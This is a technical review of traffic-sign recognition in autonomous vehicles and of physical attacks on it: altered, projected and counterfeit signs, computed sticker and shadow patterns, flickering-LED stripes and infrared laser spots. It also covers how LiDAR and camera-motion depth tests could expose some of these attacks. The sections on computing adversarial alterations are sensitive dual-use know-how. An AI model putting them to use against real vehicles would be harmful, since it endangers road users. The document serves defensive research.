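# Depth sensing and camera-only defences against false traffic signs in autonomous driving

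## How a driving system reads signs, and how a sign can be false

Traffic-sign recognition is the software in a vehicle that finds and reads road signs in camera images. In many cars it only displays the speed limit on the dashboard. In a car that drives itself, wholly or in part, its output can set the speed or stop the car. The technology is common. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence that at least thirteen use a windshield camera to read signs.

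A false sign is any sign, or image of one, that someone has arranged so that a vehicle reads an instruction the road authority did not give. A real stop sign with stickers on it can be one, and so can a speed limit projected on a wall. A camera records both as patches of colour. Measuring distance adds evidence because it can show whether there is a solid plate where the sign appears to be. A vehicle can measure distance with LiDAR, a sensor that times reflected laser light, or estimate it from the camera images. How much either method helps depends on the kind of false sign and on how the vehicle reads signs.

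### One stop sign, from image to brake

A traffic sign 200 metres ahead may cover as little as 10 by 10 pixels, according to *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), which describes a sign-reading system from the chip maker Qualcomm. Apparent width is inversely proportional to distance, so the same sign is about 20 pixels wide at 100 metres and 100 pixels wide at 20 metres.

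A driving system first detects signs with a neural network, which processes each camera frame and outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Some networks, such as the YOLO family, locate and label objects in a single pass, which is fast. Others, such as Faster R-CNN, work in two stages and tend to be more accurate. The label may be specific, such as "stop sign", or it may be only "sign", in which case a separate classifier identifies the patch inside the box as a stop sign, a yield sign or one of the various speed limits.

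One frame is weak evidence, so a tracker links the boxes from successive frames into a single object. Standard trackers assume that an object crosses the image at a constant velocity, which works well enough for cars and pedestrians but less well for signs. A sign is stationary, but over the last tens of metres its image grows and moves towards the edge of the frame faster and faster. Lazar and colleagues therefore run two motion models in parallel, one with constant acceleration and one with constant jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

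The planning software then treats the tracked sign as fact. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, calls this a trust assumption: each module relies on the output of the one before it, so an error in perception can end in sudden braking or a collision. Tesla's owner's manual page *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* describes how one production feature acts on a detected sign. The car detects the stop sign with its forward cameras, helped by GPS data. It then notifies the driver, slows down, marks the planned stopping point with a red line on the display, and stops there until the driver presses the accelerator. Recent map data improves accuracy, but Tesla tells owners that even the newest map lacks some stop signs and that the feature relies heavily on the cameras. It also warns that the car may wrongly detect a stop sign and slow down unexpectedly,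 an ordinary error that an attacker would try to cause at a chosen place.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records how much light of each colour arrives from each direction. It does not record distance, and a single image is not enough to work it out, because a small sign nearby and a large one far away can produce the same picture.

Two cameras a known distance apart (a stereo pair) get around this by triangulation. A near object shifts more between the two images than a far one, and its distance equals the focal length, in pixels, times the gap between the cameras, divided by the shift. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a gap of 30 centimetres, a sign at 20 metres shifts by 30 pixels and a sign at 100 metres by 6. A one-pixel error therefore changes the estimated distance by well under a metre at 20 metres, but by up to 20 metres at 100. Stereo also relies on matching detail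 between the two views. Cui, Chen and colleagues (2020) note in *Deep Learning for Image and Point Cloud Fusion in Autonomous Driving* that it works poorly where surfaces lack texture or objects hide one another, and that it needs a lot of computing. Software can also estimate distance from one camera, using either what a trained network has learned about scenes or the way the view changes as the car moves. All of these methods are forms of image-based depth, meaning distance inferred from pictures.

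LiDAR measures distance by sending out a laser pulse and timing its reflection. Light reflected from a sign 50 metres away comes back after about 333 nanoseconds. Each reflection, or return, has a position in space and a strength, called its intensity. Official signs have retroreflective sheeting, which sends light back towards its source so that drivers can read the sign by their own headlights. The sheeting also reflects laser light this way, so signs look unusually bright in LiDAR data. This brightness can distort nearby points, and the robotaxi company Waymo (2026) lists avoiding such distortion near highly reflective signs among the improvements in its newest LiDAR. Heavy rain, fog and snow can weaken LiDAR.

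Radar sends out radio waves to measure range, speed and angle. It works in weather where the other sensors fail, but its spatial resolution is much coarser.

None of these ranging sensors reads signs well. The white letters and red field of a stop sign lie on the same flat plate, so a perfect distance map would show a blank octagon. Intensity might reveal some of the lettering at close range, where returns are dense, but there are too few returns further away. Lazar and colleagues report that beyond 100 metres, even several LiDAR sweeps added together leave only a handful of returns on a sign. The vehicle therefore relies almost entirely on the camera for words and symbols. Waymo likewise says its cars use cameras to interpret road signs and LiDAR to attach accurate distances to the camera's images. LiDAR can therefore help check whether a sign is there, but it can seldom help check what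 the sign says.

### How LiDAR and camera work together on signs

Sensor fusion means combining the data of several sensors into one account of the scene. In the typical sign-reading pipeline that Cui and colleagues found in the research literature, the software searches the LiDAR scan for a cluster of very bright returns and projects its position into the camera image. It then crops the image at that spot and passes the crop to a classifier, which reads the sign. The method fails if something blocks the laser's view of the sign or the sign is out of LiDAR range. Some versions also check the candidate's shape or its place beside the road, and reject candidates that do not fit. These rules tend to hold only in the region they came from.

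Qualcomm's newer system gives LiDAR a smaller role. Lazar and colleagues began with a three-dimensional detector but abandoned it because the LiDAR returns were sparse and the sensors were hard to align. If the camera and LiDAR were misaligned by a fraction of a degree or a few milliseconds, the sign's image landed on empty space. Their current design starts from the camera image. It combines LiDAR sweeps over time, turns them into depth and intensity maps laid over the camera frame, and feeds the image and both maps to one network, which can shift where it samples to compensate for small misalignments. After tracking, another classifier assesses, among other things, whether the sign is readable and whether it applies to the vehicle's road.

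This change of order could matter a good deal for false signs. In the older pipeline, the software cuts out a patch to read only where LiDAR has found a bright plate, so missing LiDAR data is enough to rule a sign out. The Qualcomm paper describes LiDAR as "a supplemental feature rather than a rigid geometric constraint", and its design has no rule that rejects a sign without LiDAR returns. The network may have learned to reject such signs, but only a test with false signs would show whether it has.

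Gupta and Passerone (2026) write in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* that merging raw data or features early lets a disturbance in one sensor spread into the shared picture before it is checked. Cross-checking is easier if the system makes a separate decision from each sensor's data and merges the decisions late, though this may lose some of the benefit of joint reasoning.

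### Which fleets carry which sensors

Tesla is the large-scale example of a camera-only system. Its cars infer distance from images and use no sensor that measures it directly. Electrek's *Tesla announces it’s moving away from ultrasonic sensors* (2022) reports that the company announced in 2021 that it would drop the front radar, and a year later that it would drop the short-range ultrasonic sensors. Tesla's manual page *About Self-Driving* names only cameras as the basis of the driving features. Gupta and Passerone include a radar for recent Tesla hardware in their table of sensor suites, but they also class its perception as vision-only and list no LiDAR.

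Waymo's sixth-generation vehicle has 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs and 6 radars (Waymo, 2024). Gupta and Passerone, who call their sensor counts indicative, also list LiDAR on robotaxis from Baidu and Amazon's Zoox, and on Mercedes-Benz cars with the Drive Pilot system. They list Volvo's EX90 both with a LiDAR and in a later configuration without one.

Robotaxi fleets are still small compared with the millions of privately owned Teslas. ABC Color's *Waymo empieza las pruebas del robotaxi Ojai* (2026), citing CNBC, put Waymo's fleet at close to 4,000 vehicles in May. In Texas, the two approaches now have similar numbers of vehicles. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) counted 1,507 Tesla and 1,321 Waymo vehicles on the state's register for driverless operation in mid-November, though a registered car may not be carrying passengers. A car with LiDAR does not necessarily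 use it to check signs. Waymo describes its sensors as backing one another up, but does not say whether a sign read by the camera must also appear in the LiDAR data.

### The kinds of false sign

| Kind | Example | What the attacker needs | What the vehicle does wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered sign | Stickers on a genuine stop sign | Access to the sign or a line of sight to it, and usually a pattern worked out in advance | Misses the stop, or reads a wrong speed |
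| Phantom sign | A speed limit shown on a roadside screen | A projector, or control of a screen, in view of the road | Adopts a wrong speed, or stops for nothing |
| Sign picture | A stop sign printed on a billboard | A printed image and a surface that faces traffic | Stops for nothing |
| Counterfeit sign | A home-made speed-limit plate on a post | A plate, a post and a few minutes at the roadside | Adopts a wrong speed, or stops for nothing |
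| Moved genuine sign | A stop sign taken from a junction and set up on an open stretch | Tools and a real sign | Stops for nothing there, and may miss the stop at the junction |

An attacker can alter a sign without touching it. Gupta and Passerone cite a test in which researchers reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign with a mirror, and a classifier read it as 80 km/h.

The altered sign differs from the other four in where the error lies. There the recognition software fails: a person would still read "stop", and the network does not. The attacker has to find a pattern that has this effect, and since carmakers keep their networks secret, he normally works it out on a public one and hopes that it carries over. In the other four cases the software can do its job perfectly. There really is a picture of a stop sign on that billboard, and a better classifier will only read it more reliably. What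 the vehicle lacks is a reason to think that the sign has no authority. (Some attackers also print posters with computed patterns that a network takes for a sign and a person might not. These are sign pictures too, but they do exploit a flaw in the network.)

Security researchers usually sort attacks by effect. Wang and colleagues distinguish hiding attacks, which make the system miss a genuine sign, from appearing attacks, which make it detect a sign where there is none. The dangers they list include traffic violations, speeding and unexpected emergency braking. Neither term quite covers an attack that turns a 30 speed-limit sign into an 80. Attackers can also target the distance measurement, for instance by LiDAR spoofing, which makes the sensor detect surfaces that do not exist or miss real ones.

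### Counting the errors

Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the system makes the error the attacker wanted. The rate therefore depends on what counts as a trial and which errors count as wanted. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, distinguish targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong answer, from untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer. If an attacker alters a 30 sign to be read as 80 but the system reads it as 50, the trial is a failure by the targeted measure and a success by the untargeted one.

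The choice of trial can change the measured success rate much more. Suppose a car approaches an altered stop sign ten times, the camera takes 30 frames each time, and the detector misses the sign in 240 of the 300 frames. If each frame is a trial, the attack succeeds 80% of the time. But if the detector found the sign in enough frames to make the car stop on nine of the ten approaches, the attack succeeded on only one approach in ten. Both figures are correct, so comparing a study that counts frames with one that counts approaches means very little.

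Two more numbers measure how well a defence flags false signs. The true-positive rate is the share of false signs that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of genuine signs that it flags. If a test contains 20 false signs and 1,000 genuine ones, and the defence flags 18 of the false signs and 10 of the genuine ones, its true-positive rate is 18/20, or 90%, and its false-positive rate is 10/1,000, or 1%.

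"Positive" here means "false sign", but in papers on ordinary detection it means "sign". Accepting a phantom sign is therefore a false positive for a detector, whereas catching one is a true positive for a check that looks for false signs. The headline figure of Lazar and colleagues, an object miss ratio of 0.49% over 221,068 driving sequences, measures ordinary detection. It is the share of annotated signs that the system failed to find, so accepting a false sign would not change it.

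Because false signs are rare, a check with a 1% false-positive rate can flag far more genuine signs than false ones. If a fleet passes 100,000 genuine signs for every false one, the check flags about 1,000 genuine signs for each false sign it could catch. A car that ignored every flagged sign would then drive through genuine stop signs, which is what a hiding attack is meant to cause.

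## What a distance measurement can reveal about a sign

Distance measurements easily distinguish a real pedestrian from a photograph of one. A real person's face, chest and feet are at slightly different distances from the sensor, and all are closer than the background, whereas every point of the photograph lies on one flat surface. A genuine traffic sign is also flat, so finding that a stop sign is flat does not help a vehicle determine whether it is genuine.

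A distance measurement can still check a sign's true size, whether there is a gap between it and the surface behind, how high it stands and what holds it up, and which way it faces. These are all properties of the plate and do not depend on what someone has printed on it.

The worked numbers below are illustrative and were not measured on any vehicle. They use the same 2,000-pixel focal length and 30-centimetre stereo gap as earlier. *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (Huang, 2026) gives both values as typical of a stereo camera on a truck.

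### True size

The width of an object in the image equals its real width times the focal length, divided by its distance. Rearranged, this gives the size test:

width = pixel width × distance / focal length

To a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a stop sign 0.75 metres wide and 50 metres away appears 30 pixels wide. So does a picture of a stop sign 0.3 metres wide and 20 metres away. A single frame cannot distinguish them, but measuring the distance to each gives its actual width, which is 30 × 50 / 2,000 = 0.75 metres for the sign and 30 × 20 / 2,000 = 0.3 metres for the picture.

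The vehicle also needs the sign's expected size, which road authorities standardise. *Knowledge-Driven Dimension Estimation* (2026) describes software that uses these standards to estimate a whole sign's size from one photograph, based on parts with fixed dimensions. Its catalogue lists route-number plates as 400 millimetres square on general roads and 500 on highways. Without information about the road type, a size test has to accept both sizes, plus a margin for measurement error, and a false sign anywhere in that range passes.

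At least one commercial product seems to have had no strict size check. In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on unit with a windshield camera that warns the driver and displays speed limits. They projected speed-limit signs of various diameters onto a screen and drove towards it at about 25 km/h. The unit missed only signs smaller than 16 centimetres, and a real size check would have set a much higher minimum. The experiment is old, though, and provides little evidence about current cars.

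### Distance from a moving camera

The camera-only reply to all this is that a car does not see one frame. It sees hundreds while it drives towards the sign, and a near object grows faster in the image than a far one. If the car knows how far it has travelled between two frames, it can calculate how far away the sign was in the first:

distance = distance travelled × later width / (later width − earlier width)

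Suppose the sign grows from 30 to 40 pixels. If the car covered 12.5 metres in that time, the sign was 12.5 × 40 / 10 = 50 metres away at the start, so it is 0.75 metres wide. If the car covered only 5 metres, the sign was 20 metres away and is 0.3 metres wide. The camera images and the distance travelled are therefore enough to distinguish the genuine sign from the small picture, without a ranging sensor.

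If the later width is wrong by half a pixel in either direction, the first distance still comes out between 48 and 52 metres and the sign's width between 0.72 and 0.78 metres, which is accurate enough. The same error matters much more when the car has not moved far. After 2.5 metres the sign has grown by only 1.6 pixels, so a half-pixel error puts it anywhere from 39 to 72 metres away, with a width between 0.58 and 1.08 metres. The car therefore has to travel some distance before the camera can provide a useful estimate. At 90 km/h the car covers 12.5 metres in half a second, and a tracker that averages over many frames can reduce the error further.

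The method has two weaknesses. It needs the car's own speed from another source, such as the wheels, because the two image sequences above are identical. It also assumes that the sign is stationary, but a false sign can be on a moving vehicle. In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) attached a printed lottery advertisement to the back of a car and followed it in a closed parking lot with another car carrying a Mobileye 630 PRO. The unit read one of the lottery numbers as a 30 km/h speed limit.

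Motion can make such a picture appear to be the right size. For example, a vehicle 20 metres ahead might carry a picture of a sign 0.3 metres wide. While the following car travels 12.5 metres, the vehicle in front travels 7.5, so the gap closes by 5 metres and the picture grows from 30 to 40 pixels. Software that assumes the sign is stationary then calculates that it was initially 50 metres away and is 0.75 metres wide, the width of a genuine stop sign. This happens whenever the vehicle in front drives at 60% of the follower's speed. Stereo and LiDAR avoid this error because they measure the 20 metres directly. A camera-only system can also avoid it by recognising that the sign is on a vehicle, though this does not rely on measuring distance.

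Neural networks can also estimate distance from a single image. *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an error of around 9% for one of the best such networks of the time, against less than 2% for a leading stereo network. An error of 9% would be tolerable for the size test, as it makes a 0.75 metre sign look 7 centimetres too wide or too narrow. However, a network can learn from its training images how large stop signs usually are and judge their distance from that. Shown a 0.3 metre picture of a stop sign at 20 metres, it may then place it at 50 metres, and the size test will wrongly give a width of 0.75 metres. The test is then circular, because the network assumed the sign's usual size when it estimated the distance. Better average accuracy on genuine signs would not reveal this flaw.

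The distance is useful only if it is measured without relying on the sign's expected size. Huang's system, built to measure the distance of vehicles on highways, estimates distance separately from stereo, from the point where the object meets the ground and from the object's apparent size. It uses the last two estimates as cross-checks. For a sign, a disagreement between the stereo and apparent-size estimates would suggest that the sign is not the expected size, which is what the size test checks.

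### Precision and range

Differentiating the stereo formula shows how an error in the shift between the two images becomes an error in distance:

distance error = distance² × shift error / (focal length × camera gap)

The error therefore grows with the square of the distance. *Fisheye Stereo Vision* (Jiang, Holzel and colleagues, 2026) and *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras* (2017) derive the same formula. The Intel paper also measured a shift error of about a tenth of a pixel, and *See far with TPNET* (2018) cites a comparison in which imperfect calibration alone caused an average error of about the same size. The table below assumes a quarter of a pixel to allow for vibration, poor light and surfaces with little detail.

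LiDAR measures the distance of each point to within centimetres even when the sign is far away, but the number of points on the sign drops quickly with distance. If neighbouring beams are 0.1 degrees apart horizontally and vertically, the points are 8.7 centimetres apart at 50 metres and twice that at 100. An octagonal sign 0.75 metres wide has an area of 0.47 square metres. Dividing that area by the square of the spacing gives about 60 returns at 50 metres and 15 at 100.

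| Distance | Width of a 0.75 m sign in the image | Stereo distance error | LiDAR returns on the sign in one sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 75 pixels | 0.17 m | 382 |
| 50 m | 30 pixels | 1.0 m | 61 |
| 100 m | 15 pixels | 4.2 m | 15 |
| 200 m | 7.5 pixels | 17 m | 4 |

A stereo error of 4 metres can be small enough for the size test, which depends on the error as a share of the distance. An error of 4.2 metres at 100 metres puts the estimated width of a 0.75 metre sign off by only about 3 centimetres. Even at 200 metres, stereo could tell a 0.75 metre sign from a 0.3 metre picture. A constant bias is more dangerous than random noise because averaging over frames does not remove it. Jiang and colleagues distinguish accuracy, meaning closeness to the true value, from precision, meaning agreement between repeated measurements. The size test needs both, but a test that compares the sign with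 the wall behind it mostly needs precision, because the same bias affects both surfaces.

Placing the cameras further apart reduces the error in proportion. The width of the vehicle limits the separation to about 2 metres, according to *Depth Sensing Beyond LiDAR Range* (2020). At that separation, the error at 100 metres would drop from 4.2 to about 0.6 metres. However, two cameras that far apart are difficult to keep exactly aligned on a vibrating car.

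With LiDAR, the best size test takes the distance from the LiDAR and the width from the camera image. LiDAR returns alone give a crude outline because at 100 metres they are 17 centimetres apart, so only four or five fit across the sign. Half a pixel in the camera image corresponds to 2.5 centimetres at that distance. One good return is enough to measure the distance, provided it comes from the sign. If the two sensors are misaligned by a quarter of a degree, a point that should be at the centre of the sign is 44 centimetres to one side at 100 metres, beyond the edge of the plate. The software may then use the distance of a building in the background.

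Lazar and colleagues measured how well a LiDAR-based detector finds signs at different distances. They used average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed signs and false detections. With a single sweep, the detector scored 0.65 within 50 metres, 0.34 between 100 and 150 metres, and 0.14 between 150 and 200 metres. Combining ten sweeps raised the score in the farthest range to 0.20, but those sweeps came from later in the recording, so a car on the road would not yet have them.

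### Gap, mounting and orientation

A sign on a post usually stands some distance in front of whatever is behind it, so the measured distance should jump along the sign's outline in the camera image. A speed limit projected on a wall shows no jump, since the light is on the wall. A stop sign printed on a billboard shows a jump only at the edge of the billboard, not along the outline of the stop sign.

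This test depends on the absolute error, so stereo becomes unreliable at a much shorter range than it does when measuring size. Stereo can easily separate a sign from a wall 5 metres behind it at 50 metres, where the error is about 1 metre. At 100 metres, the error is 4 metres on each surface, and separating them is close to guesswork. LiDAR can separate them at both distances, as long as some returns land on the plate and others on the wall beside it.

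A moving camera is surprisingly good at distinguishing a real sign from a projected one. Suppose the sign stands 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to the right of the camera's line of travel, with a wall 5 metres behind it, and a mark on the wall just touches the edge of the sign in the image. After the car has driven 12.5 metres, the sign has moved 53 pixels outwards from the centre of the image and the mark only 47, so the sign has shifted 6 pixels against the wall. A projected sign would not have shifted against the wall at all. Between the two stereo images, by comparison, this sign shifts only about 1 pixel more than the wall. The method works best for signs at the side of the road, because a sign directly ahead, in the line of travel, barely moves against its background.

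Software can also check whether an apparent sign lies on a single flat surface. In their *bAdvertisement* experiments, Nassi and colleagues projected signs onto the leaves of a tree, and the Mobileye unit identified them as real. Leaves lie at different distances, so even a fairly coarse distance map should have exposed these projections.

However, many genuine signs have no gap behind them. Authorities bolt signs to walls and bridges, and they put speed-limit discs inside larger information boards. Lazar and colleagues built a classifier so that their system does not treat such a disc and its board as unrelated signs. The classifier checks that the disc's box lies entirely within the board's box, that their centres are close together in three dimensions, and that both face nearly the same way. It reached a precision and recall of 0.99 on their data. But a speed limit printed on a billboard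 could meet all three conditions, because its geometry is the same. The vehicle has to recognise the kind of board to tell the two apart.

A sign's height above the road can be calculated with the same geometry as its width. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) uses the formula to predict where a sign will appear in a victim's camera. A defender can rearrange it to find the sign's height: height above the camera = pixels above the horizon × distance / focal length. With the camera 1.5 metres above the road, a sign whose centre is 2.5 metres up appears 40 pixels above the horizon at 50 metres. A picture 20 metres away that appears at the same point in the image is only 1.9 metres above the road.

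That 40-pixel margin is small, and the same paper notes that the camera's pitch and the slope of the road also move the sign up or down in the image. If the car's nose dips by one degree, everything moves by 35 pixels. A LiDAR can avoid much of this error by measuring the plate's height above the ground directly below it, if it has returns from that ground. Lazar and colleagues say that LiDAR depth helps their detector in roughly this way, by showing whether a candidate is at a plausible roadside distance and elevation.

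How a sign is supported may reveal more than its height, but it is harder to measure. LiDAR beams are 8.7 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so about a third of the scan lines would miss a post 6 centimetres wide. About 23 scan lines span 2 metres of bare post, so enough would hit it for the LiDAR to find it. At 100 metres, only half as many lines span the same length, and about two thirds of them would miss the post.

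Orientation is the weakest of the four tests. Turning a 0.75 metre plate by 30 degrees brings one edge 37 centimetres nearer than the other. At 50 metres, LiDAR can measure that difference, but stereo's error of 1 metre is too large. A camera can use the sign's shape instead, because the turned octagon looks 13% narrower than it is tall, but an attacker can compensate by printing a stretched picture. Anyone who puts up a false sign on purpose will presumably point it at the traffic, so the test is useful mainly against pictures on the sides of vehicles and for setting aside genuine signs that face another road.

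### Which false signs fail

In the table, "pass" means that the measurement looks like that of a genuine sign. The entries apply if nobody has falsified the distance itself. Researchers have falsified both LiDAR measurements and distances estimated from images.

| False sign | True size | Gap behind | Height and mounting | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered sign | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
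| Phantom sign projected on a wall | Pass if the attacker scales it correctly | Fail | Often fail: no post, and perhaps the wrong height | Pass if the wall faces traffic |
| Phantom sign on a roadside screen | Fail if the screen is small | Fail: the edge belongs to the screen | Often fail | Usually pass |
| Sign picture on a billboard | Pass if printed at full size | Fail: the edge belongs to the billboard | Often fail | Usually pass |
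| Sign picture on a vehicle or clothing | Usually fail | Fail | Fail | Varies |
| Counterfeit sign, well made | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Moved genuine sign | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

An altered sign passes every distance test because it is a real plate on a post at the right height. Stickers are too thin to measure at these distances, and a beam of light has no thickness. A moved sign passes for the same reason, and only a map or the surrounding road could show that it is in the wrong place. A counterfeit sign also passes, though the attacker has to supply the plate. Nassi and colleagues note in *MobilBye* that a sensor that detects three-dimensional objects would stop projections, but an attacker could still build a solid sign and put it by the road. The strength of the LiDAR returns might reveal a plate without retroreflective sheeting, but it is a test of the sign's material and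 does not use the distance measurement.

The tests therefore catch attacks that use an existing surface, mainly because of the gap test. The attacker can usually choose the size of a projection or poster, but he can't easily create empty space behind it. If he cuts out the poster and mounts it on a post, it will pass the tests, but this amounts to making a counterfeit sign.

A distance sensor might also help when the camera misses a genuine sign, since it can detect a plate at sign height, but it could seldom identify which sign it is. At 50 metres, the assumed LiDAR receives 61 returns from a 0.75 metre octagon and 58 from a disc of the same width, so even the distinctive outline of a stop sign is hard to recognise from the returns.

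Comparing two distance measurements does not overcome these limits. Zhang and colleagues propose making two depth maps from three sensors, either one LiDAR and two cameras or three cameras, and raising an alarm if the maps disagree. They tested this on recorded driving data with simulated laser glare and fake LiDAR points, but not on signs. The check is meant to detect tampering with a sensor. A phantom sign on a wall would not trigger the alarm, because both maps would correctly show a wall.

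### The price of rejecting a sign

The simplest way to use these tests is to have the car ignore any sign that fails. Because false signs are so rare, even a low false-positive rate can make the car ignore more real signs than false ones.

Suppose that one sign in 100,000 is false, and that the check catches 99% of false signs and rejects 0.5% of genuine ones, half the rate in the earlier example. It would still reject about 500 genuine signs for each false one it caught, so only about 0.2% of rejected signs would be false. For a rejected sign to be at least as likely to be false as genuine, the check could reject no more than about one genuine sign in 100,000, a rate 500 times lower than the one assumed here.

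A rate of 0.5% is not pessimistic. Real signs on walls and inside larger boards fail the gap test. Temporary signs at roadworks often stand near the ground, and passing trucks knock signs out of line. The stop sign that folds out from a school bus is mounted on a vehicle, and a crossing guard holds one by hand, but these are among the most important signs for a car to obey. A designer can write an exception for each case, but an attacker could exploit each exception. Repeated measurements would not help, because the same sign on the same wall would fail every time a car passed it.

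A failed test is more useful as a reason to doubt a sign than as a reason to reject it outright, and what the car should do next depends on the sign. If the car doubts a sign that raises the speed limit, it can keep to the lower limit with little downside. If it doubts a stop sign, it can start to slow down gently and keep measuring, because the tests get much easier as it approaches, although the orientation test does so only if the car has a LiDAR.

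How long the car can wait before braking depends on its speed. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at a moderate 3 metres per second squared needs about 32 metres to stop, and at that distance the LiDAR assumed here has about 150 returns on the sign. At 100 km/h, the car needs about 129 metres and has to start braking when the LiDAR has only 9 returns on the sign.

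## Experiments with altered signs and written commands, where depth does not change

Since an altered sign passes every distance test, protection has to come from the camera images, a map, or some property of the sign other than its distance. Researchers have altered signs with stickers, shadows, flickering lamps, infrared light and reflective patches, and have proposed camera-side defences against most of these methods. Nearly all the experiments used recognition networks that anyone can download or train, so they are better evidence of how the attacks work than of how often they would succeed against a production car.

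### How an attacker computes an alteration

A classifier gives each possible sign a confidence between 0 and 1 and outputs the sign with the highest. The attacker looks for an alteration that lowers the confidence in the true sign. It has to do so from many positions, because a pattern that works at 10 metres in the shade may fail at 20 metres in the sun. The search therefore tries each candidate under many simulated distances, angles and light levels and ranks it by its average result:

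a* = argmin(a ∈ A) E(t ∼ T) [ p(y | t(x + a)) ]

Here x is an image of the genuine sign, y is the sign's correct meaning, and a is an alteration from A, the set of alterations the attacker can physically make. The function t changes the image as a new distance, angle or light level would, and T is the range of such changes. E is the average over these changes, p is the classifier's confidence, and a* is the best alteration found.

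Suppose pattern A leaves the classifier 5% confident in "stop" from straight ahead, 90% from one side and 85% from further away. Pattern B leaves it 30%, 35% and 25% confident under the same conditions. The search picks B because its average is 30% and A's is 60%, even though A has the best single result. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit 80", maximises the average confidence in that answer instead.

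An attacker with access to the network's internals can calculate how each pixel should change. Without that access, he can submit many candidates and watch the confidence scores. This is slower, but physical attacks often have few settings to choose. In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) shone a round spot of infrared laser light onto signs and had to search for only four numbers: two coordinates for the spot's position, its diameter and the laser's power.

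The method became famous through *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), in which Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier misclassified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. They had trained the classifier themselves and gave it images already cropped to the sign, so the test left out the detector that has to find the sign first. Later experiments often share this limitation.

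### Shadows and flickering light

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows Can Be Dangerous*, altered signs with a shadow of a computed shape, which leaves no trace, unlike stickers, which anyone can see and remove. On two public collections of sign images, simulated shadows made classifiers misread the signs in about 98% and 90% of cases, and real shadows did so more than 95% of the time when filmed by a moving camera. Sato and colleagues point out that the attack works only in certain light and that people can notice a shadow that does not fit its surroundings. Trees and poles also cast shadows on signs, so developers have a good reason to train their networks on shaded signs anyway.

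When a flickering lamp lights a sign, a camera can record a pattern that people do not see. Many car cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes each row of the image slightly later than the row above it. If the lamp flickers fast enough, some rows are exposed while it is on and others while it is off, so the image shows horizontal stripes, but to a person the lamp seems to stay on.

For example, suppose each row starts 25 microseconds after the previous one and the lamp flickers 1,000 times a second. One cycle of the lamp then spans 40 rows, so a sign 80 rows high shows two pairs of light and dark stripes. When the car has halved its distance to the sign, the sign is 160 rows high and shows four pairs. This change in the pattern may change the classifier's output.

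Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, built GhostStripe, a system that lights the sign with coloured LEDs, tracks the approaching vehicle and adjusts the flicker so that the stripes stay in place on the sign. They wanted the sign to be misread the same way in frame after frame, because software that monitors the recognition results could easily detect an answer that keeps changing.

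In outdoor tests with a camera model from the reference design of Baidu's Apollo driving system, the basic version of the attack produced a wrong answer in up to 94% of frames. The attacker cannot choose which wrong answer it produces, because this version cannot control where the stripes start. A second version can control this and succeeded up to 97% of the time, but someone would have to install a sensor on the power wire of the victim's camera, for instance during a repair. The attack mainly targeted the classifier.

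The same researchers propose a software defence, GhostBuster, which detects the stripes and then tries to restore the sign's normal appearance. It brought classification accuracy back to 80% in over half of the trials, and to 100% in over 5% of them. The repair is only partial, but a car that detected the stripes could at least treat the sign as doubtful. A camera with a global shutter would prevent the stripes altogether because it exposes all rows at once, though the lamp could still brighten or tint the whole sign.

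### Infrared light

Camera sensors respond to infrared light just beyond the visible spectrum. Most cameras have a filter that blocks it, but some carmakers leave the filter out because the extra light helps at night. According to Sato and colleagues, who cite earlier research, the Tesla Model 3's cameras have no such filter. Without the filter, an infrared spot on a sign appears in the camera image as a purple, magenta or orange blotch, while the driver sees an ordinary sign.

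Indoors, with the camera and the laser 3 metres from real stop signs and 25 mph signs, the optimised spot defeated every network tested in every trial. A randomly placed spot succeeded in at most 20% of trials against stop signs, so optimisation accounted for most of the attack's success there. Against speed-limit signs, the random spot succeeded in 10% to 100% of trials, depending on the network. The network it defeated every time already performed poorly on ordinary signs, with an average precision of only 0.18.

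The stop-sign attack was also harder to transfer to other networks, which matters because an attacker can seldom work on the carmaker's own network. Stop-sign patterns computed on one classifier failed completely on three others in one set of tests and on two of three in another, whereas the speed-limit patterns worked on all of them. A large white surface with a few digits seems easier to disturb than a red octagon with a word on it.

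Sato and colleagues drove a camera towards the signs outdoors at 5, 8 and 13 km/h, and the attack succeeded in at least 80.5% of frames. A car needs 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but these drives started only 12 metres from the sign, so they did not cover the stretch of road where the car would make its decision. The daytime tests were also done in weak light, about 980 lux. Another team measured about 7,000 lux on a cloudy day and 18,000 on a sunny one. Sato and colleagues do not expect the attack to work in strong sunshine without a considerably more dangerous laser.

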